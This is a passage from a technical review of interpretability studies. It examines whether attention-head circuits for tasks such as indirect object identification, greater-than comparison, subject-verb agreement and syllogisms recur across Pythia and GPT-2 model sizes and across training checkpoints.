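Pythia-1B is the best model for settling this question because both studies include it. A researcher could use path patching to identify its name-mover, S-inhibition and copy-suppression heads on one set of prompts, then run two interventions on new prompts and record accuracy and logit difference.

| Intervention | Expected if the circuit carries the answer | Expected if it doesn't |
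|---|---|---|
| Remove the previous-token heads, but give the S-inhibition heads their normal outputs | The preference for "Mary" largely recovers | The preference stays weak or reversed |
| Give the name movers S-inhibition signals from a sentence in which Mary gives the drink, and leave everything else unchanged | The preference moves strongly towards "John" | The preference for "Mary" hardly changes |

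The restoration test would show whether the previous-token heads matter through the known circuit or in some other way. As a control, it would need at least ten random sets of eight heads from the same layers, excluding other previous-token heads. If removing the previous-token heads barely lowered the logit difference, there would be nothing to restore, and accuracy would have fallen because the model predicted words other than the two names.

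The signal swap tests Xu's claim that the answer is in place before the later heads act. Recording the copy-suppression heads separately would be important, since they could keep "John" low even if the name movers had switched to copying it.

A third test could examine how the heads work in combination. Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, show that experiments which change one component at a time can miss interactions between two. They propose measuring the answer in four conditions. Let A be the normal output of an S-inhibition head and B that of a name mover, let A′ and B′ be replacements from another prompt, and let y be the logit difference. The interaction is

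[y(A′, B′) − y(A′, B)] − [y(A, B′) − y(A, B)].

Each bracketed term is the effect of changing the name mover's output. The result is zero if that effect is the same whether or not the S-inhibition head has changed. Kadu and colleagues found almost no interaction in GPT-2 small, where it was 2.62% of the name mover's usual effect in the median run. The changes were also small in all eight sentence templates in a repeat on 24 new prompts. Kadu and colleagues treat the result as exploratory, partly because their comparison with control heads was inconclusive.

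A similarly small interaction in Pythia-1B would suggest that its S-inhibition heads influence the answer mainly by changing what the name movers write, as the circuit requires. A large interaction would mean that the name movers' contribution depends on the S-inhibition heads in some other way as well, which could help explain why removing both groups did so much more harm than removing either alone. Xu's ablations can't distinguish these cases because the remaining heads could change their outputs.

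Running the same tests on Pythia-410M and Pythia-1.4B would then address size more directly, since the two models have the same number of layers and heads. The tests should also include GPT-2 small. Its name movers are already known, so the results would show how often Xu's selection rules find the right heads and how much harm to expect from removing them.

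## Do circuits for greater-than, agreement and syllogisms carry over to other sizes?

The evidence on whether circuits carry over to other sizes is weaker for greater-than, agreement and syllogisms than for indirect object identification (IOI). Most of it concerns what models of different sizes can do, or whether one kind of attention head exists in all of them. None of the studies below compared the connections between head roles at different sizes.

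| Task | Main circuit or head studied in | Other sizes examined | What researchers compared across sizes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greater-than | GPT-2 small | Pythia, 70M to 12B | Behaviour, and the presence of two head roles |
| Next item in a series | Pythia-1.4B | GPT-2, Pythia and Llama 2, 31M to 12B | One head role, and part of its computation |
| Agreement and pronouns | No single model | Pythia, 70M to 12B | Behaviour, and whether MLPs do most of the work |
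| Syllogisms | GPT-2 medium | The other GPT-2 models, and Pythia from 70M to 1B | Behaviour, one head role, and the route information takes |

### How GPT-2 small picks a later year

Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, gave GPT-2 small sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17". GPT-2 splits 1732 into the tokens "17" and "32", so a sensible next token is any two-digit number above 32. Because many answers are right, they scored the model on all of them at once:

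probability difference = P(years after the start year) − P(all other years)

The score lies between −1 and 1. If the model puts 85% of its probability on 33 to 99 and 10% on 00 to 32, the score is 0.75. GPT-2 small averaged 0.817 over 10,000 sentences. Its probabilities jump just after the start year and fall 15 to 20 years later, perhaps because few wars or dynasties in its training text last longer.

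To find the circuit, Hanna and colleagues used path patching with altered sentences in which the start year ends in 01. A component that normally raises the years after 32 then raises the years after 01, which include wrong answers. The circuit they found has seven heads and four MLPs:

1. Heads 5.1, 5.5, 6.9, 7.10, 8.8, 8.11 and 9.1 attend from the end of the sentence to "32" and copy it into the final position. At this stage the token they raise most is "32" itself, which is a wrong answer.
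2. MLP 8 reads the output of the first six of these heads and acts mostly through later MLPs. Cutting its direct path to the logits lowered performance by 14%, and cutting its path through the later MLPs lowered it by 39%.
3. MLPs 9 and 10 raise the years above 32. MLP 10 acts mainly on the logits directly.
4. MLP 11 raises roughly the first fifty years after 32, which limits how long the event can last.

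When Hanna and colleagues fed the 01 sentences to the parts of the model outside the circuit, the probability difference was still 0.727, about 89% of the full model's. When they corrupted only the circuit, the probability difference fell to −0.366, so the model favoured wrong years.

Most of the 3,072 neurons in MLP 10 have almost no effect on this task. Each of the others raises the scores of some years and lowers the scores of others in a fixed pattern, and the start year only changes the strength of this effect. A single neuron therefore can't compare two years, but the patterns of the ten most important neurons add up to a rough greater-than operation.

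It is less clear how the neurons come to be set correctly. The residual stream arranges start years in numerical order. Removing the directions that hold this order barely changed performance, even though the order looks like a natural basis for comparing years. The MLPs could be working as a lookup table, with a learned set of later years for each start year.

GPT-2 small also uses the circuit when it gives the wrong answer to "The war ended in the year 1732 and started in the year 17", where it still predicts years after 32. Given "1732 is smaller than 17", it repeats 32 instead. Reversed sentences like the first would be a useful test of larger models. A model that answers both the original and reversed versions correctly must either have some way of switching this circuit off or use a different one.

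Hanna and colleagues studied only GPT-2 small and suggested studying larger models next. They describe a circuit that researchers could look for in GPT-2 medium, large and XL, but they did not test whether those models have it.

### The comparison step is untested in Pythia

Tigges and colleagues ran the same task on every Pythia model from 70M to 12B, using 200 sentences. All but the smallest ended training with similar scores. They extracted circuits from models up to 2.8B and found induction heads and successor heads in them, both of which they treat as contributing to greater-than.

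Induction heads and successor heads would both help with this task. The sentence contains "17", then "32", then "17" again. An induction head continues this kind of pattern, so it would attend to "32" and raise its probability. Two of the seven heads in GPT-2 small, 5.5 and 6.9, are induction heads in the IOI circuit. A successor head attending to "32" would raise the probability of "33", a correct answer.

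Finding these roles doesn't establish that Pythia's late MLPs compare the years as those of GPT-2 small do. Tigges and colleagues planned to check this. The version of their paper presented at a 2024 workshop sets out three tests:

- whether the late MLPs raise correct years above incorrect ones on average
- whether the heads that feed them raise the start year, or the year after it, most
- whether those heads attend mainly to the start year.

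The text refers to plots of the results, but none of the paper's figures shows them. The appendix of the NeurIPS version covers only IOI. The paper's claim that algorithms stay the same across sizes is therefore based only on IOI.

The second test would also have been too lenient to settle the question, because a head that copies "32" and a head that turns it into "33" would both pass. The MLPs would have different amounts of computation left to do in the two cases.

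Xu provides causal evidence for one size, Pythia-1B, using the same method as for IOI. The five heads that attended most from the end of the sentence to the start year were 4.1, 6.7, 7.0, 8.5 and 11.6. Removing them lowered accuracy from 99.6% to about 31%. Removing five random heads from the same layers had no effect in any of ten tries.

An accuracy of 31% is roughly what one would expect if the start year no longer reached the end of the sentence. Xu's start years ran from 02 to 88, and if they were spread evenly, a model that always answered "29" would be right on 31% of them. In Pythia-1B, as in GPT-2 small, a few heads seem to carry the start year to the end of the sentence.

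These heads have little else in common. By Xu's measures, 7.0 is an induction head, 4.1 attends mostly to the first token of any text, and 11.6 fits no category. Removing the model's strongest induction heads as a group lowered accuracy by less than one point. Induction heads may still contribute, because accuracy can again barely change while the margin shrinks. In OLMo-1B, for example, removing the five corresponding heads lowered accuracy by only 0.6 points but cut the average logit difference between later and earlier years from 5.0 to about 3.0.

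Xu didn't ablate any MLPs, so the comparison itself is untested in Pythia-1B. Some of the wiring must also differ from that of GPT-2 small, where heads 8.8, 8.11 and 9.1 feed the MLP of their own layer. Pythia runs attention and the MLP in parallel within each layer, so a Pythia head could do the same job only by feeding the MLP of a later layer.

### Successor heads exist from 31 million to 12 billion parameters

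Successor heads are the best evidence outside IOI and induction that a head role recurs at many sizes. Gould, Ong and colleagues (2023), in *Successor Heads*, defined them by the succession score described earlier. For a token such as "Monday", they computed

output scores = W_U · W_OV · MLP₀(W_E · token)

Here W_E turns the token into the list of numbers that enters the residual stream, MLP₀ is the first layer's MLP, W_OV is the head's fixed transformation, and W_U converts the result into logits. The test covered eight kinds of series, including numbers up to 200, months and letters, and a head counted as a successor head if it passed on more than half of all the tokens.

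Gould and colleagues found successor heads in GPT-2, Pythia and Llama 2, in models from 31 million to 12 billion parameters. Both ends of that range must be Pythia models, since GPT-2 ranges from 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters and the smallest Llama 2 has about 7 billion. The test for these heads doesn't show that a head ever attends to the right token, or which components supply its input.

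They then studied one head, 12.0 in Pythia-1.4B, to see how it handles numbers, months and days. They decomposed the output of the first MLP with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that expresses a model's internal activity as a sum of a few directions. Ten of these directions correspond to final digits. The direction for 2, for instance, is present for "2", "32", "second" and "February". Applying the head to it raises the scores of numbers ending in 3.

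Editing these directions changed the head's output in the predicted way. When Gould and colleagues subtracted the direction for 5 from the representation of "fifth" and added the one for 7, the head favoured "eighth". When the new digit was larger than the old one, such edits worked in 89% of cases for the numbers 20 to 29 and in 53% for months. The edits failed for days and letters.

Gould and colleagues report similar number representations in the other models they examined. This is one of the few results on any of these tasks that bears on whether two models perform the same computation, not just whether they have heads with the same role. However, their detailed experiments are on a single model, and even there the final-digit account is incomplete. Head 12.0 favours later items in a series over earlier ones, and the ten directions don't produce this bias, so the head must also use other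 information about order.

The successor heads' bias toward larger numbers might matter for greater-than, because a successor head that attends to "32" would favour larger numbers before any late MLP acts. The heads in GPT-2 small's circuit mainly raise "32" itself. If the successor heads in Pythia's circuits share this bias, they could perform some of the comparison that MLPs perform in GPT-2 small. Ablating the late MLPs while leaving these heads intact would show how much of the comparison the heads perform.

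A successor head can also do things other than continue a series. On ordinary text where head 12.0 helped, about 38% of its benefit came from continuing a series. It also helped to complete acronyms, for example by attending to "Defense" when the next token was "OSD". Successor heads in two models can therefore differ in what else they do.

Xu's ablations on series such as days and months seem to suggest that the mechanism varies between models. Xu chose candidate successor heads by how strongly they attended to the latest item relative to other positions. In Pythia-1B, the top candidate was head 3.5, which gives 91% of its attention to the previous token and 7% to the latest item. In OLMo-1B, all five candidates were in the first layer. Xu concludes that Pythia's successor mechanism has a different structure.

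A simpler explanation is that this selection rule doesn't find successor heads. OLMo's candidates are in the first layer, so they can't read the output of the first MLP, which is where the mechanism that Gould and colleagues describe starts. In Pythia-1B, ablating the five candidates lowered accuracy by 38 points, but the results of the random controls varied too much to show that these heads matter more than others. A much better test would be to score every head of Pythia-1B by what it writes and ablate those that pass.

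### Agreement and pronouns depend mostly on MLPs

Tigges and colleagues also studied two grammatical tasks. In subject-verb agreement, a model given "The keys on the cabinet" should assign a higher probability to "are" than to "is". In the pronoun task, a model given "So Paul is such a good cook, isn't" should assign a higher probability to "he" than to "she". Pythia models above 70M again ended training with similar scores.

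They say only that MLPs dominate the circuits for both tasks, that attention heads contribute little, and that they confirmed this in Pythia. They give no figures, so we can't tell whether the balance between MLPs and attention heads is the same at 160M as at 2.8B.

Both circuits must include some attention heads. In "The keys on the cabinet", the model makes its prediction at "cabinet", so at least one head must move the information that the subject is plural to that position. The MLPs may then do most of the computation that turns "plural" into "are", much as they use "32" to raise the probability of later years in GPT-2 small.

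Even with figures, "mostly MLP" would be hard to compare across sizes, because it depends on how one divides the model into parts. Each layer has one MLP in both models, but Pythia-160M has 12 heads per layer and Pythia-2.8B has 32. If the heads in a layer contribute equally, each head in the larger model looks less important next to the MLP, even if attention as a whole contributes just as much.

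The larger obstacle is that MLPs have no counterpart to head roles. The scores that Tigges and colleagues use to recognise a name-mover or successor head apply only to heads. Finding that MLPs dominate in two models narrows down where to look but doesn't show whether the models use the same steps. A proper comparison would need to examine individual neurons, as Hanna and colleagues did for one MLP, and check whether groups of neurons in each model respond to plural subjects and make plural verbs more likely.

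### A syllogism circuit in GPT-2 medium

Kim, Valentino and Freitas (2024), in *Reasoning Circuits in Language Models*, come closest to comparing a whole circuit across sizes. They gave models prompts of the form "All A are B. All B are C. Therefore, all A are", with random letters, and counted an answer as correct if "C" scored above "B". They chose GPT-2 medium for the main analysis because its average accuracy was more than five times that of GPT-2 small.

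The task is difficult for the model because the prompt ends with "all A are", the same words that come before "B" in its first sentence. Copying the earlier text therefore gives the wrong answer.

| What the heads do | Heads | Work at | Attend to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the first sentence, raising "B" | 9.9, 11.1, 12.1 | Final "are" | First "B" |
| Detect that "B" has occurred before | 5.8, 6.1, 6.15, 7.2 | Second "B" | The token after the first "B" |
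| Write against "B" | 11.10 | "C" | Second "B" |
| Copy the answer | 14.14, 15.14, 18.12 | Final "are" | "C" |
| Lower the score of "B" at the end | 19.1 | Final "are" | Second "B", and "A" |

(Two more heads, 17.2 and 23.10, also favour "B", with more diffuse attention.)

In the third step, which is unusual, head 11.10 places its signal against "B" at the position of "C" rather than at the end of the prompt. Heads that later attend to "C" can then carry both the letter and the signal to the final position. The model first favours "B" and then moves away from it, so Kim and colleagues describe the whole process as error correction, and no part of it resembles applying a rule of logic.

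Six of this circuit's 14 heads (6.15, 7.2, 9.9, 14.14, 15.14 and 19.1) are also in the IOI circuit that Merullo and colleagues identified in the same model. Five of them seem to do much the same job in both circuits, but 9.9, which helps detect the repeated name in IOI, pushes towards the wrong answer here. GPT-2 medium therefore seems to reuse a general procedure for avoiding a repeated word, although different heads steer the model away from that word in each task. In IOI, S-inhibition heads redirect the attention of the name movers, while here head 11.10 suppresses the word directly.

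Kim and colleagues tested the circuit by ablation. Removing its heads steadily lowered the logit difference, and keeping only those heads while setting every other head to its average output fully restored it. They got the same results when they replaced letters with numbers or "All A are B" with "Each A is B".

With real words, the circuit was sufficient when the premises were true ("All men are humans. All humans are mortal") but not when they were false ("All pilots are people. All people are blond"). Ablating it hurt performance in both cases, so the model still used it, but false premises also involved other heads. GPT-2 medium scores only 67% on the task with letters, so the circuit reflects a tendency more than a reliable skill.

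### Where the syllogism pattern breaks down

For the other models, Kim and colleagues used activation patching. They ran each model on an altered prompt, restored one normal activation at a time, and measured how much of the preference for "C" over "B" returned. This identifies the heads and positions that matter, but not which heads pass information to which others.

All four GPT-2 models suppressed "B" in a similar way. Information about the repeated "B" moved to the position of "C", where a head wrote against "B". GPT-2 small differed from the others in the second half of the process. When Kim and colleagues traced how the letters reach the end of the prompt, the effects in GPT-2 small had the opposite sign, which they attribute to its low accuracy. The model seems to have the suppression step, but the signal for "B" is still the strongest at the end.

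In Pythia the pattern depends less neatly on size:

| Model | Accuracy with letters | With true premises | With false premises | Pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 19% | 2% | 2% | Erratic |
| Pythia-160M | 0% | 12% | 21% | Erratic |
| Pythia-410M | 99% | 40% | 51% | Compatible with GPT-2 medium |
| Pythia-1B | 30% | 31% | 43% | Compatible with GPT-2 medium |

Pythia-160M never preferred "C" when the prompt used letters. One would expect this from a model that repeats the first sentence and has no working suppression to correct it, though Kim and colleagues don't test this explanation.

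Pythia-1B's internal pattern looks like that of GPT-2 medium, yet it does worse than chance at choosing between "B" and "C". The two models seem to share a mechanism but give different answers. This can happen if both suppress "B" but the suppression in Pythia-1B is too weak to overcome its tendency to answer "B".

Kim and colleagues conclude that the mechanism generalises to models that are large enough. They put the threshold at about half a billion parameters, although Pythia-410M falls below it. The failures at 70M and 160M fit that conclusion, but the drop from 99% in Pythia-410M to 30% in Pythia-1B doesn't. The number of layers and heads may matter, since Pythia-410M has as many of each as GPT-2 medium and Pythia-1B has far fewer. Testing Pythia-1.4B, which matches Pythia-410M in both, would help to separate the effect of size from that of design.

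The comparison also makes similarity easy to find, because Kim and colleagues chose the suppression head in each model by hand, from its patching score and its place in the overall pattern. Among hundreds of heads, one may look roughly right by chance. They guarded against this by checking what the chosen head writes, but outside GPT-2 medium they reported no ablations of it and didn't use path patching to test whether induction heads feed it. The evidence supports a recurring suppression role and a similar route for the information, but it doesn't yet show that the heads are connected in the same way.

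In the larger GPT-2 models, more heads contribute, and in more complicated ways. Kim and colleagues suggest that world knowledge interferes more as models grow, and note that GPT-2 XL does worse with letters but better with words. But the more complicated pattern appeared on prompts made of letters, which require no facts about the world. The larger models could equally be spreading the same roles over more heads. Ablating the extra heads in GPT-2 XL, separately for letters and words, would help distinguish these explanations. If the heads carry world knowledge, removing them should change the answers about pilots and people much more than the answers about A and B.

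## Do heads keep their roles as training goes on, and does size change the timing?

Pythia models of different sizes develop the same head roles at nearly the same point in training, but individual heads often lose those roles later. Tigges and colleagues tracked both changes over 300 billion training tokens. In the indirect object identification (IOI) circuit, heads with the known roles kept roughly the same share of the influence throughout, even when different heads took over those roles. Two studies from 2026 show how much can change inside a model without affecting its accuracy.

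### When the heads appear

Tigges and colleagues scored the heads in each model's circuits at every checkpoint, using the role tests described earlier, and summed the scores for each role. In most models, induction heads appeared soon after 2 billion tokens, and greater-than comparison followed immediately. Successor heads appeared at about the same time. Name-mover heads appeared between 2 and 8 billion tokens, as the models learned IOI or just before. Copy-suppression heads appeared in the same period, but their speed and strength varied more between models. In an earlier workshop version, Tigges and colleagues plotted only the first head in each model to take on each role and found the same timings, so the agreement doesn't depend on summing scores.

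These timings are approximate because the published checkpoints are far apart. Pythia models train on about 2.1 million tokens per step, and the checkpoints around this point are at steps 512, 1,000 and 2,000, or 1.1, 2.1 and 4.2 billion tokens. An induction head that forms at step 600 and one that forms at step 950 would both first appear at the step 1,000 checkpoint, so two model sizes could form induction heads hundreds of steps apart and still seem to form them at the same time.

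*Mechanistic Data Attribution* covers the smallest models in more detail. Researchers retrained four sizes of Pythia with the original settings but saved checkpoints much more often. In each model, they picked one strong previous-token head and one strong induction head and identified the period in which each formed. The table shows when those periods ended.

| Model | Previous-token head | Induction head |
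|---|---|---|
| Pythia-14M | Step 1,200 (2.5 billion tokens) | Step 2,000 (4.2 billion) |
| Pythia-31M | Step 1,100 (2.3 billion) | Step 1,200 (2.5 billion) |
| Pythia-70M | Step 900 (1.9 billion) | Step 1,000 (2.1 billion) |
| Pythia-160M | Step 700 (1.5 billion) | Step 800 (1.7 billion) |

In all four models, the previous-token head formed before the induction head, as one would expect if the induction head needs its output. Both kinds of head formed earlier in the larger models. The researchers chose where each period ended, and the induction scores at those endpoints ranged from 0.30 in Pythia-70M to 0.51 in Pythia-160M, so the rows aren't strictly comparable. But Pythia-160M reached the highest score in the fewest steps, so a lower cutoff can't explain why it was fastest. Chance probably isn't the main reason either, since Trott found that previous-token heads emerged at roughly similar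 checkpoints in every seed of Pythia-14M.

Size therefore affects the timing among the smallest models, but only slightly. The gap between Pythia-14M and Pythia-160M is about 2.5 billion tokens, less than 1% of the full training run.

### Why bigger models don't keep learning faster

For each of their four tasks, Tigges and colleagues found a size beyond which larger models learned no faster. All models above 70M parameters learned the pronoun task at roughly the same rate, and all models above 160M did so for greater-than comparison. On IOI, the models from 410M to 2.8B learned fastest. Pythia-6.9B and Pythia-12B were slower, with learning curves more like that of Pythia-160M. Gains from size also diminished on four multiple-choice tests, including one of school science questions.

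The heads that support these tasks also seem limited in how quickly they can form, which Tigges and colleagues suggest may explain the limit on how quickly models learn the tasks. They connect the shared timing across model sizes to the quantization model of neural scaling, a theory in which models learn the most frequently useful skills first. The Pythia models all train on the same text, so the repeated names and phrases that make a skill worth learning early are equally common for small and large models.

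This theory explains the similarities between model sizes better than the occasional differences. Pythia-12B and Pythia-1.4B were trained on data with the same frequency of repeated names, so that frequency can't explain why the larger model learns IOI more slowly. The learning rate is a possible cause, since EleutherAI used lower rates for larger models, but nobody seems to have tested this. The theory also predicts an order of learning but not its timing, such as whether name movers should appear after 2 billion tokens or 20 billion.

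*Mechanistic Data Attribution* tests how different training data would affect heads, which comparing Pythia models can't show. The researchers estimated how much each training passage had strengthened a chosen head, then retrained the models, either repeating the most helpful passages or stopping the models from learning from them. These passages made up at most 10% of the text in the period studied. Repeating them made the heads form sooner, and blocking them delayed or weakened the heads. Doing the same with random passages had little effect.

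Many of the most helpful passages for induction heads were highly repetitive, such as XML files, LaTeX documents and strings of meaningless characters. The researchers generated artificial text using patterns from the passages that had helped Pythia-14M, and added it to the training of all four models. This raised induction scores at the end of the formation period by 10–16%. Patterns from Pythia-14M raised Pythia-160M's score by 9.8%, compared with 2.6% for its own patterns. This is good evidence that the same kind of text drives induction heads at all four sizes, which supports the shared-data explanation.

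Changing the data affected when the heads formed more than whether they formed. Models trained with the helpful passages repeated and models trained with them blocked eventually reached similar scores. The helpful passages were also spread evenly through the period, and passages from one part of the period also worked in another. The researchers conclude that induction heads form through steady accumulation, not in response to a few special examples.

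When they blocked a random 95% of the training passages, the induction score in Pythia-14M still rose noticeably, so the number of updates to the model may matter as well as the number of useful examples. Comparing Pythia sizes can't separate the two effects, because every size takes the same number of steps with the same amount of text in each.

### Heads swap roles in Pythia-160M

Once a model had learned one of the four tasks, Tigges and colleagues found only small dips in its performance, apart from a decline in subject-verb agreement in Pythia-70M. The heads' behaviour was less stable than task performance. Across the models, total successor behaviour eventually fell, but performance on greater-than comparison did not. Tigges and colleagues suggest that fewer heads may have been producing successor behaviour, each with a larger effect on the answer.

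Tigges and colleagues tracked up to five heads for each role in Pythia-160M. Head 4.6 became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and suddenly stopped acting as one at 30 billion, a tenth of the way through training. Head 5.9 was the main successor head until late in training, when it lost that role just as head 11.0 became a stronger successor head. They think self-repair, in which some heads make up for the loss of others, may keep performance steady during such changes, but they didn't test this.

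Head 4.6 may have been an induction head that happened to copy names well for a while, rather than a name mover. Saldaña Ulloa found that it is the strongest induction head in the finished Pythia-160M. Induction heads also copy words, and the test for name movers doesn't check where a head attends. Layer 4 is also early for a name mover in a 12-layer model. If head 4.6 was an induction head all along, its score dropped without the IOI circuit losing an important part. Measuring where the head attended in IOI sentences before and after 30 billion tokens would distinguish the two possibilities.

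### Why a level ratio suggests a stable algorithm

Tigges and colleagues computed their three IOI ratios at every checkpoint of Pythia-160M after all the head roles had appeared, and at about a third of the checkpoints of the larger models. The ratios stayed fairly level and did not shift dramatically when individual heads gained or lost a role.

The ratio is informative because the researchers reclassified the heads at each checkpoint. Suppose, with invented numbers, that name-mover and copy-suppression heads account for 3 of 4 units of direct effect on the answer, a ratio of 75%, and that one name mover supplies 2 of those 3 units. If that head loses its role and another name mover takes over its 2 units, the ratio stays at 75%. If a head with no known role takes them over, the ratio falls to 25%. A steady ratio therefore suggests that when a head drops out, its replacement does a similar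 job.

However, a ratio can stay level even when the model changes how it gets its answer. The ratio for the last step combines name movers and copy-suppression heads. If name movers fell from 60% of the effect to 20% while copy-suppression heads rose from 15% to 55%, the total would still be 75%, but the model would have gone from mainly copying "Mary" to mainly suppressing "John". The ratio for the earliest step also combines two kinds of head, induction and duplicate-token. The ratios leave out the MLPs, and because the measurements start only once every role is present, they can't show whether the model first solved the task by some other method.

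A ratio also doesn't show how many heads contribute to the answer. He and colleagues measured this at 29 checkpoints of the original Pythia-160M run, using the same output swaps as in GPT-2 small to test whether chosen heads can switch the model's answer. From step 20,000 (about 42 billion tokens) onwards, accuracy stayed between 94% and 100%, but the share of sentences on which the single most effective head could switch the answer fell from a peak of 93% to 29%.

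The smallest set of heads that He and colleagues found to meet their 90% threshold changed size 12 times between successive checkpoints, ranging from one head to five. Some of these changes may be trivial, since a set that falls from 90.1% to 89.9% no longer counts. The larger sets also came from a search that could have missed smaller ones. But neither problem affects the fall from 93% to 29%, because they tested every head individually.

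These results don't conflict with the level ratios. Part of one name mover's work could shift to four others while name movers as a group kept the same share. He and colleagues didn't assign roles to the heads, so we can't tell from their results whether this happened. Their results do show that the circuit's concentration can change greatly while both accuracy and the ratios stay about the same. An ablation that severely impairs Pythia-160M at one checkpoint might do little at another, even if the algorithm is the same at both.

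### The agreement circuit moves to a different head

The IOI ratios cover only one task. Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, followed subject-verb agreement through training at the level of individual MLP neurons. They studied Pythia-1B and ten training runs of Pythia-410M, using pairs of prompts such as "The key to the cabinet" and "The keys to the cabinet". To get a pair right, a model had to prefer "is" after the first and "are" after the second.

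Both sizes learned the task at about the same time. At step 512, every model was right on less than 2% of pairs. By step 2,000, Pythia-1B was right on 99.0% and the typical Pythia-410M run on 96.9%. Accuracy then fell, and by the end of training it was 94.8% for Pythia-1B and 91.7% for the typical Pythia-410M run. Pythia-1B's errors at the end of training came from sentences in which the nearer noun differed in number from the subject.

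To find the heads that carry the subject's number to the end of the sentence, Yao and colleagues swapped each head's output with its output on the paired sentence and measured

sufficiency = (G − G after the swap) / (G − G on the paired sentence),

where G is the log-probability of "is" minus that of "are". A value of 100% means that swapping the head's output has the same effect as swapping the subject itself. For head 13.7 in the finished Pythia-1B, G was 3.48 normally, −1.25 after the swap and −3.48 on the paired sentence. Its sufficiency was therefore 4.73 / 6.96, or 68%. Replacing its output with an average removed 67% of the preference for the right verb.

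Early in training, heads 15.7 and 15.2 carried nearly all the information. By step 18,000, about an eighth of the way through training, head 13.7 had become the most important, and it stayed so until the end. Head 15.2 remained as a weaker second route. The Pythia-410M runs showed similar turnover. None of the 11 models had the same three leading heads at step 2,000 and at the end.

The MLP neurons that register the subject's number were more stable. At step 18,000 in Pythia-1B, Yao and colleagues needed 21 neurons at the subject to account for at least half of the effect. All 21 had been in the larger set of 42 at step 8,000, and 18 were still in the final set. Path patching showed that neurons which had acted mostly through head 15.7 gradually came to act through head 13.7. In this case, the model changed heads but kept much of the circuit on either side of them.

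The number of neurons needed usually fell in the first half of training and then levelled off, but in two of the Pythia-410M runs it rose sharply at steps 83,000 and 123,000, where the training loss had spiked.

Yao and colleagues also built a small circuit for the fully trained Pythia-1B from head 13.7 and 18 neurons. Ten of the neurons respond to plural subjects, and the other eight, at the end of the sentence, promote or suppress the matching verb. Swapping the circuit's outputs had 83% of the effect of swapping the subject. They chose some of the parts by hand and don't present the circuit as the complete mechanism, but it also worked on other sentence structures and on sentences from Wikipedia.

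One of the 128 attention heads in Pythia-1B carries about two-thirds of the information that determines the verb. This qualifies the claim by Tigges and colleagues that attention heads contribute little to subject-verb agreement, although few heads may be involved.

The study gives less clear evidence about whether the algorithm is stable. At every stage of training, the model registers the subject's number, moves it to the end of the sentence and uses it to choose a verb. Yao and colleagues point out that almost any solution would have to do this, so the algorithm could hardly have changed at that level of description, though it changed a good deal at the level of neurons and heads. IOI is a better test of stability because a model could choose "Mary" in several ways, such as copying it or suppressing "John".

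### Do larger models keep more of the same heads?

Tigges and colleagues compared the nodes in each model's circuits across checkpoints. The Jaccard similarity of two circuits A and B is

J = nodes in both A and B / nodes in either A or B.

They smoothed this with an exponentially weighted average, so that each new comparison with earlier checkpoints counts for half:

smoothed value now = 0.5 × previous smoothed value + 0.5 × J now.

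(The formula printed in the paper averages only the current and previous values of J, but the text describes an average over all the earlier checkpoints.)

Suppose a circuit has ten nodes at each of two consecutive checkpoints, and eight nodes appear in both. There are 12 different nodes, so J is 8/12, or 0.67. If the previous smoothed value was 0.90, the new one is 0.78. Replacing a fifth of the circuit therefore lowers the curve only modestly, and a brief exchange of heads can be almost invisible in it.

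Larger models generally had higher smoothed similarity and fewer sudden changes, while Pythia-70M and Pythia-160M were the most volatile. Even after it had formed, the pronoun circuit changed substantially late in training. Tigges and colleagues also compared each checkpoint's circuit with the final one, without smoothing. Nodes entered and left at every checkpoint, but the circuits gradually became more like the final one. A similar comparison of edges, weighted by importance, gave a smoother curve, so much of the turnover may involve weak components near the cut-off for inclusion.

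The trend with size needs a baseline, because some overlap occurs by chance. If two random circuits each contain a share p of the model's nodes, their expected similarity is about p / (2 − p), which is 0.05 when p is 10% and 0.33 when p is 50%. Tigges and colleagues don't report this baseline, so part of the difference between model sizes could come from circuits covering a larger share of some models than of others.

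*Mechanistic Data Attribution* seems to show the opposite, though only for very small models. When the researchers changed the training data of Pythia-14M, the induction scores of its heads changed by at most about 0.1, mostly in the same direction, and the induction heads kept their role. In Pythia-160M, one head's score fell by 0.26 and it stopped acting as an induction head, while other heads became stronger. The researchers suggest that larger models have more spare heads that can take over a role. Pythia-14M has only 24 heads, compared with 144 in Pythia-160M.

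They describe this observation as preliminary. It also concerns a different kind of stability, because it shows how heads respond to altered data in roughly the first 2% of training, whereas Tigges and colleagues followed unaltered models to the end of training. Both studies find that roles move between heads in Pythia-160M. In larger models, a circuit may keep most of its nodes while its most important heads change, as happened in every Pythia-410M run that Yao and colleagues studied. A high similarity score for a large model therefore isn't a good reason to expect a particular head to keep its role.

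## How much do circuits differ when model size stays the same?

Circuits can differ a lot between two searches of the same model, two training runs of the same architecture, or two wordings of the same task. A difference between a small model and a large one is therefore weak evidence about the effect of size unless it is bigger than the differences found at a fixed size. Most researchers who compared sizes studied only one training run of each, so they couldn't measure how much circuits vary between runs. At a fixed size, a circuit's edges vary most. The roles of attention heads seem to vary less, though few researchers have looked for the same roles in several training runs.

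### Repeated searches of the same model

Bayat Makou and colleagues ran ACDC, which removes edges one at a time, on a literal copying task in five Pythia models from 70M to 1.4B. Each prompt contained five random words, a sixth word, ten other words and then the first five again, so the correct next word was the sixth. In the corrupted version, random words replaced the repeated five.

One experiment tested whether models copy rare and common words with different circuits. The researchers sorted words into four bands by how often each occurs in Pythia's training text, and matched the bands for word length. A fifth condition mixed words from all four bands in proportion to those frequencies. For each condition, they generated three new sets of prompts and searched each of the five models for a circuit once per set, which gave 75 circuits.

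The table shows the average Jaccard similarity between the edges of two circuits from the same model. The last column gives the expected similarity between two random circuits that keep the same share of the model's edges.

| Model | Same band, new prompts | Different bands | Random circuits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.18 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.07 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.45 | 0.43 | 0.02 |
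| Pythia-1B | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.05 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.39 | 0.37 | 0.01 |

If two circuits have the same number of edges, a similarity of 0.80 means that they share about 89% of them, and 0.39 means about 56%. So in Pythia-1.4B, just drawing new prompts of the same kind changed nearly half the edges in a circuit. Switching to rarer or more common words lowered the similarity by only another 0.01 to 0.03.

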